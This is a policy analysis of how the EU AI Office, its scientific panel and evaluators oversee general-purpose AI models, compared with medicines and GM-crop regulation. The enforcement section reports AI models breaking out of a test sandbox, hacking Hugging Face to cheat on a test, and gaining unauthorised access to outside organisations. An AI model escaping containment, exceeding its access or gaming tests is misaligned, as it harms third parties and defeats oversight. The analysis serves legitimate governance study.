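*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) governs the panel. At least four-fifths of the members must come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, and no country may have more than three. Members may not work for a developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare their interests, and the Commission publishes the declarations.

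This rule leaves room for judgment about members whose organisations test models professionally. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. Excluding everyone with such links would remove some of the people who know most about testing the latest models.

The panel also depends on the Commission in its daily work. The Commission appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation and picks the members for each task after consulting the chair. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, provide the panel's secretariat. The secretariat must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. However, members can start preparing a warning about a model at any time without the Commission's approval. They would apparently do this unpaid, because the regulation provides fees only for tasks the AI Office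 requested.

### What happens after an alert

Article 90 of the AI Act lets the panel issue its formal warning, a qualified alert, if it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel must describe the facts and give its reasons, but it does not have to prove that the model is dangerous.

An alert needs the support of a simple majority of all members, or 31 of the 60. It fails if 30 members vote for it, five vote against and 25 do not take part. The panel's rules of procedure may provide for a silence procedure, in which members who do not object count as agreeing. If the panel used this for alerts, a majority would be much easier to reach.

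The AI Office must decide within two weeks of receiving a complete alert whether to use any of its powers to request information, evaluate the model or demand measures from the developer. If it decides not to, it closes the alert.

The Office can extend this deadline by asking for more information, because the alert does not count as complete until the panel has supplied it. If the panel sends an alert on 1 March, the Office asks for more data on 12 March and the panel replies on 20 March, the Office has until 3 April. The two weeks cover only the decision to act, and no deadline applies to any evaluation of the model that follows.

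Article 19 of the European Commission's 2025 regulation does not require the Office to give reasons for closing an alert. This looks deliberate, or at least odd, because the same regulation requires reasons for less important refusals, such as turning down a national authority that wants the panel's help or rejecting the panel's request for information from a developer. The panel could still invoke Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which requires EU authorities to give reasons for their decisions, but it is unclear whether that duty covers closing an alert.

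If the Office closes an alert without acting, governments may not hear of it either. The Office must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it acts on an alert, but the regulation has no provision for informing the Board when the Office decides not to act. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, apart from confidential material, but the regulation does not specify whether an alert counts as one of these.

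If the Office acts, the secretariat appoints a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel to advise the Commission on the measures. The experts who gave the warning can therefore stay involved, but the Commission does not have to follow their advice.

### Requests for information

The Commission's mildest power is to request information. It can demand the documentation a developer must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance, according to Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*. Before sending a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company.

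The panel can ask the Commission to send such a request on its behalf. The member leading the task needs the backing of a third of the panel, or 20 members, and must show that the task cannot be done without the information. The Office has two weeks to process this request too.

Only the rapporteur and the two contributors may see what the developer sends back. This protects trade secrets, but it could make it harder for members to agree on an alert. If the evidence of a risk is in a developer's confidential test results, at least 28 of the 31 members needed for a majority would have to vote for the alert without seeing those results.

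### Evaluations

Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model in two situations. It can check whether a developer is complying with the Act if the information it received on request is insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks, "in particular" after a qualified alert, without first having to request information. In both cases it must consult the AI Board, but national governments do not vote on the evaluation.

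The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Governments had a say in these rules through a comitology committee.

The Commission can demand as much access to a model as the developer's employees have. This may include the source code, the servers that run the model, and the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training. The weights are among a developer's most closely guarded secrets because anyone who has them could run the model on their own computers. Testers can also ask to inspect and change the state of the system while they are using it. An ordinary customer can only send the model questions and read the answers.

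The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logs that would record what the testers do. Otherwise the developer could find out which questions the testers asked and train the model to answer those well, without making it any safer.

If the Commission wants outside experts to run the evaluation, it can select them through an open call, a standing list based on such a call, or public procurement. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly. It must then check whether the evaluation work would affect any task the member is already doing for the panel and, if so, give that task to somebody else.

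When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any contracts with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months, as well as shared ownership, management or staff. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. The developer whose model is being evaluated can object to an expert, and the Commission can end the appointment if the objection clearly proves that the expert does not meet the criteria.

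### Restricting or recalling a model

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine. The developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding instead of taking further action.

The Commission can demand that a developer reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. An alert from the panel or a worrying answer to a request for information is not enough. The text sets no such condition for restricting or recalling a model, although the Commission would find it hard to justify a recall as proportionate without having tested the model.

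The Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It can do so only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health, and evidence that at first sight shows a breach of the Act. This is the closest the rules come to a refusal of authorisation, but the Commission has to make the case against the model. It could not use this power to stop a developer that has followed all the rules from releasing a dangerous model.

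### Who tests the models

| Source of evidence | Who chooses the testers or experts | Access | Check on independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own tests | The developer | Full | None, because they are its own staff |
| External evaluators | The developer | Whatever the developer agrees to | The AI Office is working on a scoring system |
| Evaluators appointed by the Commission | The Commission | Up to the level of the developer's employees | The Commission examines contracts and other links with developers |
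| The scientific panel | The Commission | Information from developers, for up to three members per task | No job or contract with a developer that could affect independence |

Developers' own tests are the most extensive, since their staff know the models best and can test them throughout training. But developers also have an interest in reassuring results. The AI Act therefore also calls for outside evaluators, as does the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that developers can follow to show they comply with the Act.

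The developer still picks these evaluators and usually pays them. The AI Office wants to score them on their qualifications and their independence from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The participants suggested clearer criteria for financial and management independence, the requirement that an evaluator dependent on developers' fees would find hardest to meet. The Office published its response in October but described its views as provisional.

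The Office is also exploring embedded evaluations, in which outside experts work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. The experts could study models that the company uses only internally, review its incident records and talk to its staff. An evaluator who tests a finished model for two weeks before its release would miss most of this.

On 27 November 2026 the Office invited proposals for a January workshop on embedded evaluators. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks who should grade these evaluators, how much they should be able to publish and when a developer may redact their reports. The last question matters because a developer allowed to redact a report's main finding could remove most of the report's value to the public.

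It is unclear which organisations, if any, currently test models for the AI Office under contract. The 2026 regulation requires evaluators to declare their interests but does not require the Commission to publish their names. Unlike with the members of the panel, outsiders therefore cannot easily check whether the Office's testers also work for the companies whose models they test.

### Enforcement in 2026

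In July 2026, less than two weeks before the Commission's powers took effect, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment. They used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet and then hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that they did this to cheat on the test they were taking. In a separate incident that summer, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

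Stan's title refers to the AI Office's evaluation unit, a team of 36. The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) noted that by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining its powers. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, found the Office's approach before August "very cooperative".

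On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. They discussed incidents in which developers had lost control of models, whether people can still monitor the newest models, and AI systems that improve themselves. Virkkunen told the panel that the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world. In a speech five days later, she said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring how people use the models.

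OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents about the summer's incidents voluntarily. The AI Office considered these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission has since confirmed that it sent requests to the two companies and that the panel contributed questions after its October meeting.

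According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to answer the Office's questions about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed in their risk assessment, safety and security as a result. According to a news story summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Office also wanted information on reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

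So far, the panel has mainly helped the Office ask better questions. At its first in-person meeting, on 23 November, it was still working out the scope of its first projects, on evaluations, cyberattacks, manipulation, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The Commission's account of the meeting mentions no qualified alert or formal evaluation. Neither appears to have taken place by early December, although an alert could have remained confidential because the panel sends alerts through a secure channel.

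The panel may see a serious risk even though it has not issued an alert. The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents were already public, and the Office had begun asking about them, so it would have learned little from an alert. But an alert would have put more pressure on the Office to go beyond questions, because it would have had to decide within two weeks whether to act.

A legal dispute could limit what the Office does next. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model's release. Constantin reports that some lawyers argue the Office therefore cannot act on the incidents, which happened during tests. If the lawyers are right, the Act is weakest when a developer knows least about what a new model can do. The exemption is a less convincing defence if the model was already on the market when it was tested, because the developer's duty to assess and reduce the model's risks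 then clearly applies.

Campaigners want the Commission to go further. In November, three organisations that work on AI policy, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, urged EU leaders in an open letter to follow up the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, removal from the market and fines. Researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. They also object that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and want the EU to build the capacity to verify these claims, such as how much computation a company used and how its models performed in tests.

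The campaigners are right about verification, since a request for information produces only the developer's own account. It is harder to judge from outside whether the Office should already have started an evaluation, because the companies' answers are not public. The Office must first find those answers insufficient if it wants to evaluate a model for compliance, but it only has to consult the AI Board if it wants to investigate systemic risk. An incident in which a model broke out of its test environment and attacked another company seems a strong enough reason for an investigation of that kind.

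## Which lessons from medicines and food apply to the AI Office?

Experience with medicines and food best supports three rules: publish the experts' findings, explain in writing any decision not to follow them, and set a deadline with consequences if the Commission misses it. The AI Act only partly includes each of these, and the EU could add the rest without creating a new agency. The medicines system also depends on companies having to prove that a product meets the requirements before they can sell it, and that rule would be much harder to copy.

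### One disputed finding under three sets of rules

Suppose the AI Office hires a laboratory to test a model that is already on the market. On 1 March the laboratory reports that the model gives users substantial help towards making a biological weapon. The developer replies that a biology student could find everything in the model's answers in a library, and that its filters would have stopped a real attacker.

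No law applies the procedures for medicines or GM crops to AI models, so the first two timetables are hypothetical adaptations. They treat the laboratory's report as the experts' opinion and the model as an already authorised product.

Under rules like those for medicines, the developer could ask for a re-examination. It would have until 30 April to submit its grounds, and new lead experts would have until 29 June to review them. The developer could argue that the laboratory had misread the results, but could not submit tests of a corrected version, because a re-examination uses only the original data. Governments would then vote on the Commission's draft, and the final decision would be due by 4 September. The model would probably stay on sale until then, as Translarna did for 14 months after the CHMP confirmed its negative opinion. In an emergency, governments could suspend it sooner on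 their own territory, as EU law lets them do with medicines.

Under rules like those for GM crops, the report would be public and anyone, including the developer, could comment on it. The Commission would have until 1 June to send governments a draft decision. It could weigh other legitimate factors, such as the model's value to medical research. If governments deadlocked twice, the Commission could decide for itself whether to restrict the model. The renewal of T25 maize took seven months from EFSA's opinion, and at that pace the decision here would come in early October. But the Commission could also leave the case open for years, as it did with maize 1507.

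Under the AI Act, the laboratory reports to the Commission, which can ask the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model. The Commission can first hold a dialogue with the developer and make any commitments the developer offers binding. Article 93 sets no deadline for any of these steps. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can then examine most of the Commission's file, which would let them check the laboratory's methods.

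The Commission could order the model off the market sooner only if the danger were urgent and there were initial evidence of a breach of the Act. The laboratory's report might provide that evidence if it showed that the developer had failed in its duty to reduce the model's risks.

If the Commission did nothing, the public might never hear of the report, because the laboratory must keep sensitive information confidential. The scientific panel could force a decision within two weeks by issuing an alert, but the rules on evaluations don't require the AI Office to show the panel the report.

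| | Rules like those for medicines | Rules like those for GM crops | The AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Commission, unless enough governments oppose its draft | The Commission, unless enough governments oppose its draft | The Commission |
| By when | 4 September | Draft by 1 June, no fixed date for a final decision | No fixed date |
| Duty to explain a departure from the report | Detailed explanation with the draft | Explanation with the draft | None |
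| If nobody acts on a released model | It stays on the market | It stays on the market | It stays on the market |
| If nobody acts on the same report before release | The model stays off the market | The model stays off the market | The developer can release it |

None of these procedures guarantees that the Commission will get the science right, and the developer might be right. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) found in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* that tests of AI models often had weak methods. Rewording the questions could change the results substantially, and one science test gave noisy results over ten runs. Tests can also understate a danger. Meta tested whether its Llama 3 model would comply with harmful requests, but did not account for users removing its safeguards, which they could do cheaply. The developer's argument about its filters would therefore be convincing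 only if attackers could not remove or get around them.

### Publishing the findings

Outsiders can compare a decision with the advice behind it only if they can read the advice. EFSA published its opinions on maize 1507, so Weimer and Pisani could show that the Commission's proposal left out most of the risks EFSA had identified.

The AI Act requires some publication, but the scientific panel's secretariat can withhold an opinion that would disclose the "strategic interests of the Union". The European Commission's 2025 regulation does not define that phrase. The rules on evaluations do not require the Commission to publish reports by hired testers.

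Publishing a model's biological weapons test in full could help people who want to build such weapons. A short notice could avoid this by giving only the model version, the laboratory's conclusion, its degree of confidence and the Commission's response. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends that independent testing organisations specify which version and uses each finding covers and what the evaluators did not examine. The main drawback would be the time the AI Office spent editing reports and arguing with developers about what to remove.

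### Explaining a decision not to follow them

The Commission rarely departs from the CHMP's opinions, but it has reasons to follow them besides its duty to explain departures, so the rarity of departures does not prove that the duty works.

Pesticide approvals provide better evidence. The Commission's reports on the five substances the European Ombudsman examined were so unclear that readers could not tell whether the Commission had found a safe use or overlooked a danger.

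The AI Office has no duty to explain itself when it closes an alert or takes no action on a tester's report. Such a duty would add little work, perhaps a few pages of writing per case.

If the courts applied the stricter Pfizer test, the Commission could reject the report's findings only by giving reasons of at least the same scientific level. This might give too much weight to AI tests whose methods are still unreliable. For now, a duty to explain without that requirement would probably suit the AI Office better.

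### A deadline with consequences

Medicines have a 67-day timetable, so delays are easy to see, as they were with Translarna. In the GM procedure, Pioneer, the developer of maize 1507, won in court, but neither that victory nor the deadline for a draft decision led to a final decision on the maize.

A lawsuit is an even weaker remedy for delay by the AI Office. Pioneer wanted a decision because it could not sell its maize without one, whereas the developer of a suspect AI model profits while the Commission delays, so the pressure to decide would have to come from somebody else. For example, if the Commission had not decided within 30 days of a serious finding, the AI Office could be required to report the case to the AI Board and the scientific panel and explain the delay. This suggestion is an inference from the food and medicines cases, not an existing proposal.

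The two-week limit on alerts is the only deadline for the AI Office to respond to a warning about a model. A deadline for acting on test results would put pressure on an evaluation unit that had 36 staff in July 2026, according to Stan. The Office might then close difficult cases too early, or commission fewer tests so that it had fewer results to act on.

### Sending questions back

Returning a scientific opinion to the body that wrote it can improve a decision, as the Commission's question about a smaller group of patients did for Glybera. It need not take long, as with Leqembi, but repeated returns can delay a decision, as with maize 1507. These cases support allowing a specific written question with a deadline for the answer, and limiting the number of returns.

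The AI Act does not limit how often the Office can extend the deadline on an alert by asking the panel for more information. The rules on evaluations contain no procedure for asking a hired tester to reconsider, although the Office could include one in the contract.

To address both of the developer's objections in the biological weapons case, the Commission could ask the laboratory to repeat the test with the developer's filters on and off, and to compare people using the model with people using only a search engine.

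Sending a scientific opinion back to the experts is riskier when the product is already on sale. A new medicine stays off the market while experts reconsider it, but a released AI model remains available. A rule that lets the Commission send opinions back should therefore also let it restrict a model temporarily while it waits for an answer. It can currently order such measures only if there is initial evidence of a breach.

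### Conflicts of interest

The Commission lost the Hopveus case over the choice of experts, not over whether the drug worked. The duty of impartiality applies to all EU institutions, so the AI Office could also lose a case about a dangerous model over its choice of experts.

The AI Act's rules on testers already cover more than their contracts with developers. The European Commission's 2026 regulation also requires the Commission to consider whether it has appointed the tester before. This is sensible because a laboratory that depends on the AI Office for work also has a reason to please it.

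The rules set no deadline for objecting to a tester, so a developer could wait to object until it had seen an unfavourable result. Requiring developers to raise known conflicts before testing begins would take little effort and prevent some wasted work. Developers would still need a way to object to conflicts discovered later.

Excluding every tester with links to the industry would leave few specialists. According to Kalkar and colleagues, outside evaluators usually work with developers that invite or pay them. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to place independent evaluators inside their companies, and Anthropic then worked with the consultancy Accenture to set up a full evaluation business. More people are therefore gaining experience of testing advanced models, but many will have worked with a developer whose models the AI Office needs to test, or with one of that developer's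 competitors.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The AI Act does not require authorisation before a model's release, so even if a tester is not convinced that a model is safe, it stays on the market until the Commission has a case against it, whereas a drug stays off the market if the CHMP is not convinced that it is safe enough. The closest comparison from medicines is the withdrawal of a drug already on sale, where the court in *Artegodan* also expected the authority to justify the change.

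According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the AI Office assesses certain systems built on general-purpose models before they go on the market. These assessments cover the finished system rather than the model inside it. The paper found 136 provisions on evaluation and verification in 16 of the 20 jurisdictions, but few were binding, and developers most often assessed themselves. Only the EU and South Korea had binding evaluation duties that applied to the company that built the model.

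General-purpose AI also has no agreed equivalent of the benefit-risk test for medicines. The CHMP judges a drug for a particular disease and group of patients, and the people who bear the risk are mostly those who may benefit. A general-purpose model has millions of uses, and the victims of a biological attack planned with its help may never have used it. GM crops are a closer comparison in this respect, because their environmental risks also affect people who did not choose them, but the EU has not agreed on how to weigh those risks either.

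*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) shows that the field is far from a common test. It raises the question of how developers could apply their criteria for acceptable risk more consistently, so that outsiders can compare them. A test could be based on a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe to use in a specific setting. Methods for building safety cases for advanced AI are still at an early stage.

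A drug's active ingredient stays the same, but an AI developer may replace or update its model before a six-month procedure ends. Kalkar and colleagues therefore argue that evaluators should review a finding again when the developer releases a new version. Keeping findings up to date is harder for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the AI Act assumes a system's risks stay relatively stable after release, and that agents can adapt in ways that break this assumption.

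Rapid change in AI models can also help, because a developer may be able to fix a dangerous model within days, whereas a drug company cannot easily remove a side effect. The AI Office would therefore need to test corrected versions quickly, which it could not do in a re-examination limited to old data. However, neither a fix nor a recall would reach copies that people had already downloaded.

Drug companies and AI developers hold most of the evidence about their products, but a drug company that withholds important data risks being refused authorisation. According to Kalkar and colleagues, AI developers have given outside evaluators limited access to their models and very little time. In principle, the AI Office can overcome this reliance on developers more easily than the EMA because it can test the product itself, though it is not yet known to have done so.

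Finally, the experts who advise on AI are closer to the body that decides than those who advise on medicines and food. The EU moved its food scientists out of the Commission after the BSE scandal, but the AI Office's testers are its own staff or contractors, and the Commission appoints the scientific panel. These experts may still judge independently, but if they gave the Commission the answer it wanted, the public would find it harder to tell. Publication and written reasons therefore matter more for the AI Office than for the EMA.

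### Proposals for approval before release

Several proposals address the lack of authorisation. They start from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which both assesses medicines and decides whether to authorise them, so they do not address the EU's split between expert and decision-maker.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, interviewed 20 experts and reviewed the literature for *Safe before sale* (2023). It concluded that the most capable AI models were at least as complex as the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices and could pose risks just as severe. It recommended that developers prove their models safe before release, with mandatory audits by third parties. Regulators could also test models under real conditions on a limited scale.

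The institute identified three drawbacks:

- The cost of approval could drive out smaller developers and strengthen the largest ones.
- The FDA assesses devices for narrow uses, so its methods might miss unexpected abilities and risks to society as a whole.
- Regulators might depend too heavily on the industry's expertise.

The institute's answers included lighter rules for small companies, more monitoring after release and a larger group of independent experts. It also wanted the regulator to be as well funded as those in other safety-critical fields, with large developers paying part of the cost. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority had more than 1,000 staff and its nuclear regulator about 700, and the institute thought an EU agency would need much more funding than they had.

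*Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by the American research group AI Now Institute, is more sceptical. It concludes that the FDA's approach works best for particular applications, where a regulator can test whether a product is safe and effective. With a general-purpose model, nobody can list all the possible harms in advance. The paper suggests looking instead at how financial regulators handle risks to the whole banking system.

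This is a serious objection to certifying a model as safe in general, but a weaker one to checking it for a few specific dangers. A regulator can test whether a model helps with biological weapons without foreseeing every other harm. An approval limited to such dangers would be more practical, though the public might mistake it for a guarantee of general safety.

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) defends a broader scheme for the United States. Developers would need approval to train a model, release its weights or offer access to it online, and they would have to make a safety case before development began. The scheme would catch dangers that arise inside a company before release, but it would also require developers to argue that a model is safe before anyone could test it. The paper concedes that some danger comes from research, which product approval would not cover.

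### Public or private testers

Who does the testing need not depend on whether the EU introduces approval. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared auditing in nine high-risk settings, mostly in the United States. Public authorities were more involved where information was sensitive, checks were costly, risks were uncertain and outsiders could suffer serious harm. In aviation, authorities design the checks, collect the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors do most of this work under the authorities' supervision.

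For AI, they recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to a model's internal workings. Under public oversight, private firms could audit a developer's management and security and run tests that only put questions to a model. All four conditions apply to the biological weapons test, so by this logic the AI Office should take part in it instead of leaving it entirely to a contractor.

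Stein and colleagues estimate that public bodies in a jurisdiction the size of the EU might need hundreds of employees for this work. They call the estimate rough, and their study compares who conducts audits, not how well the audits work. Even if the estimate is too high, the gap between hundreds of employees and 36 is large enough to matter. Wider enforcement of the AI Act faces the same shortage. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents requires expertise and investment that governments struggle to provide.

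*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes relying more on private auditors, who would have secure access to confidential information and would verify developers' claims about safety and security. This would avoid depending entirely on governments for technical skill and speed.

Some American states are moving in this direction. Kalkar and colleagues report that California passed a law in September 2026 that lets the state officially recognise independent verification organisations but does not require developers to use them. Illinois will require large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028.

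Kalkar and colleagues warn that private testers could come to serve the industry if developers choose them, pay them and control their access. They therefore want to separate payment from evaluation. They also argue that the testers should not decide which risks justify regulation. EU food law similarly separates risk assessment from risk management.

### The case for and against an EMA for AI

The European Parliament called for an EU agency for AI in 2017 and again in 2019. In *Foundations for the Future*, Stix (2021) set out roles it could play, such as coordinating national efforts or investigating AI systems, and thought it could plausibly exist within ten years, but did not recommend a particular design. Stix now sits on the scientific panel.

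An agency modelled on the EMA would test models or examine developers' evidence, then publish its opinion, while the Commission would keep the power to decide. Its main advantage would be that everyone could see when the Commission departed from that opinion. The agency could also recruit and plan its tests without depending on the department that has to negotiate with developers.

However, much of the EMA's strength comes from national medicines regulators, and few national AI authorities are likely to have comparable experience with the most advanced models. A new agency would probably have to recruit from the same small group of specialists as the AI Office. The Office would still need some of those specialists to understand the agency's opinions and enforce the rules. Separating testing from enforcement could also slow the response to an urgent danger, because staff who find a problem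 can now pass it directly to colleagues with the power to act.

Creating an agency would take years. The latest reform of EU pharmaceutical law took more than three and a half years from proposal to publication, and most of it will not apply until two years after that. An agency designed around today's tests could therefore be out of date by the time it opened, and Stix warns that institutions are difficult to change once they exist.

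Under an arrangement like the one for GM crops, restricting a dangerous model would also take longer if governments had to vote on each measure, and a large enough majority could block the restriction. Voting would give national governments a role in each decision, but they could have a say in the general rules without voting on each model.

Smaller changes are more realistic. The Commission could probably add the duties to publish, explain and meet deadlines by amending its two implementing regulations. This requires a vote by a committee of member states but no new law from Parliament. The scientific panel could also do more of the work of an expert agency. Paskov and colleagues propose a taskforce of independent researchers, within either the panel or the AI Act's advisory forum, to set and update standards for testing models. Common standards would make it easier to judge whether the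 laboratory or the developer was right about a model.

The panel would need more independence from the Commission to play this role well. A separate budget and secretariat would give it some of EFSA's independence for much less than a new agency would cost. The Commission would still make the decisions, but it would have less control over the work of the scientists who advise it.
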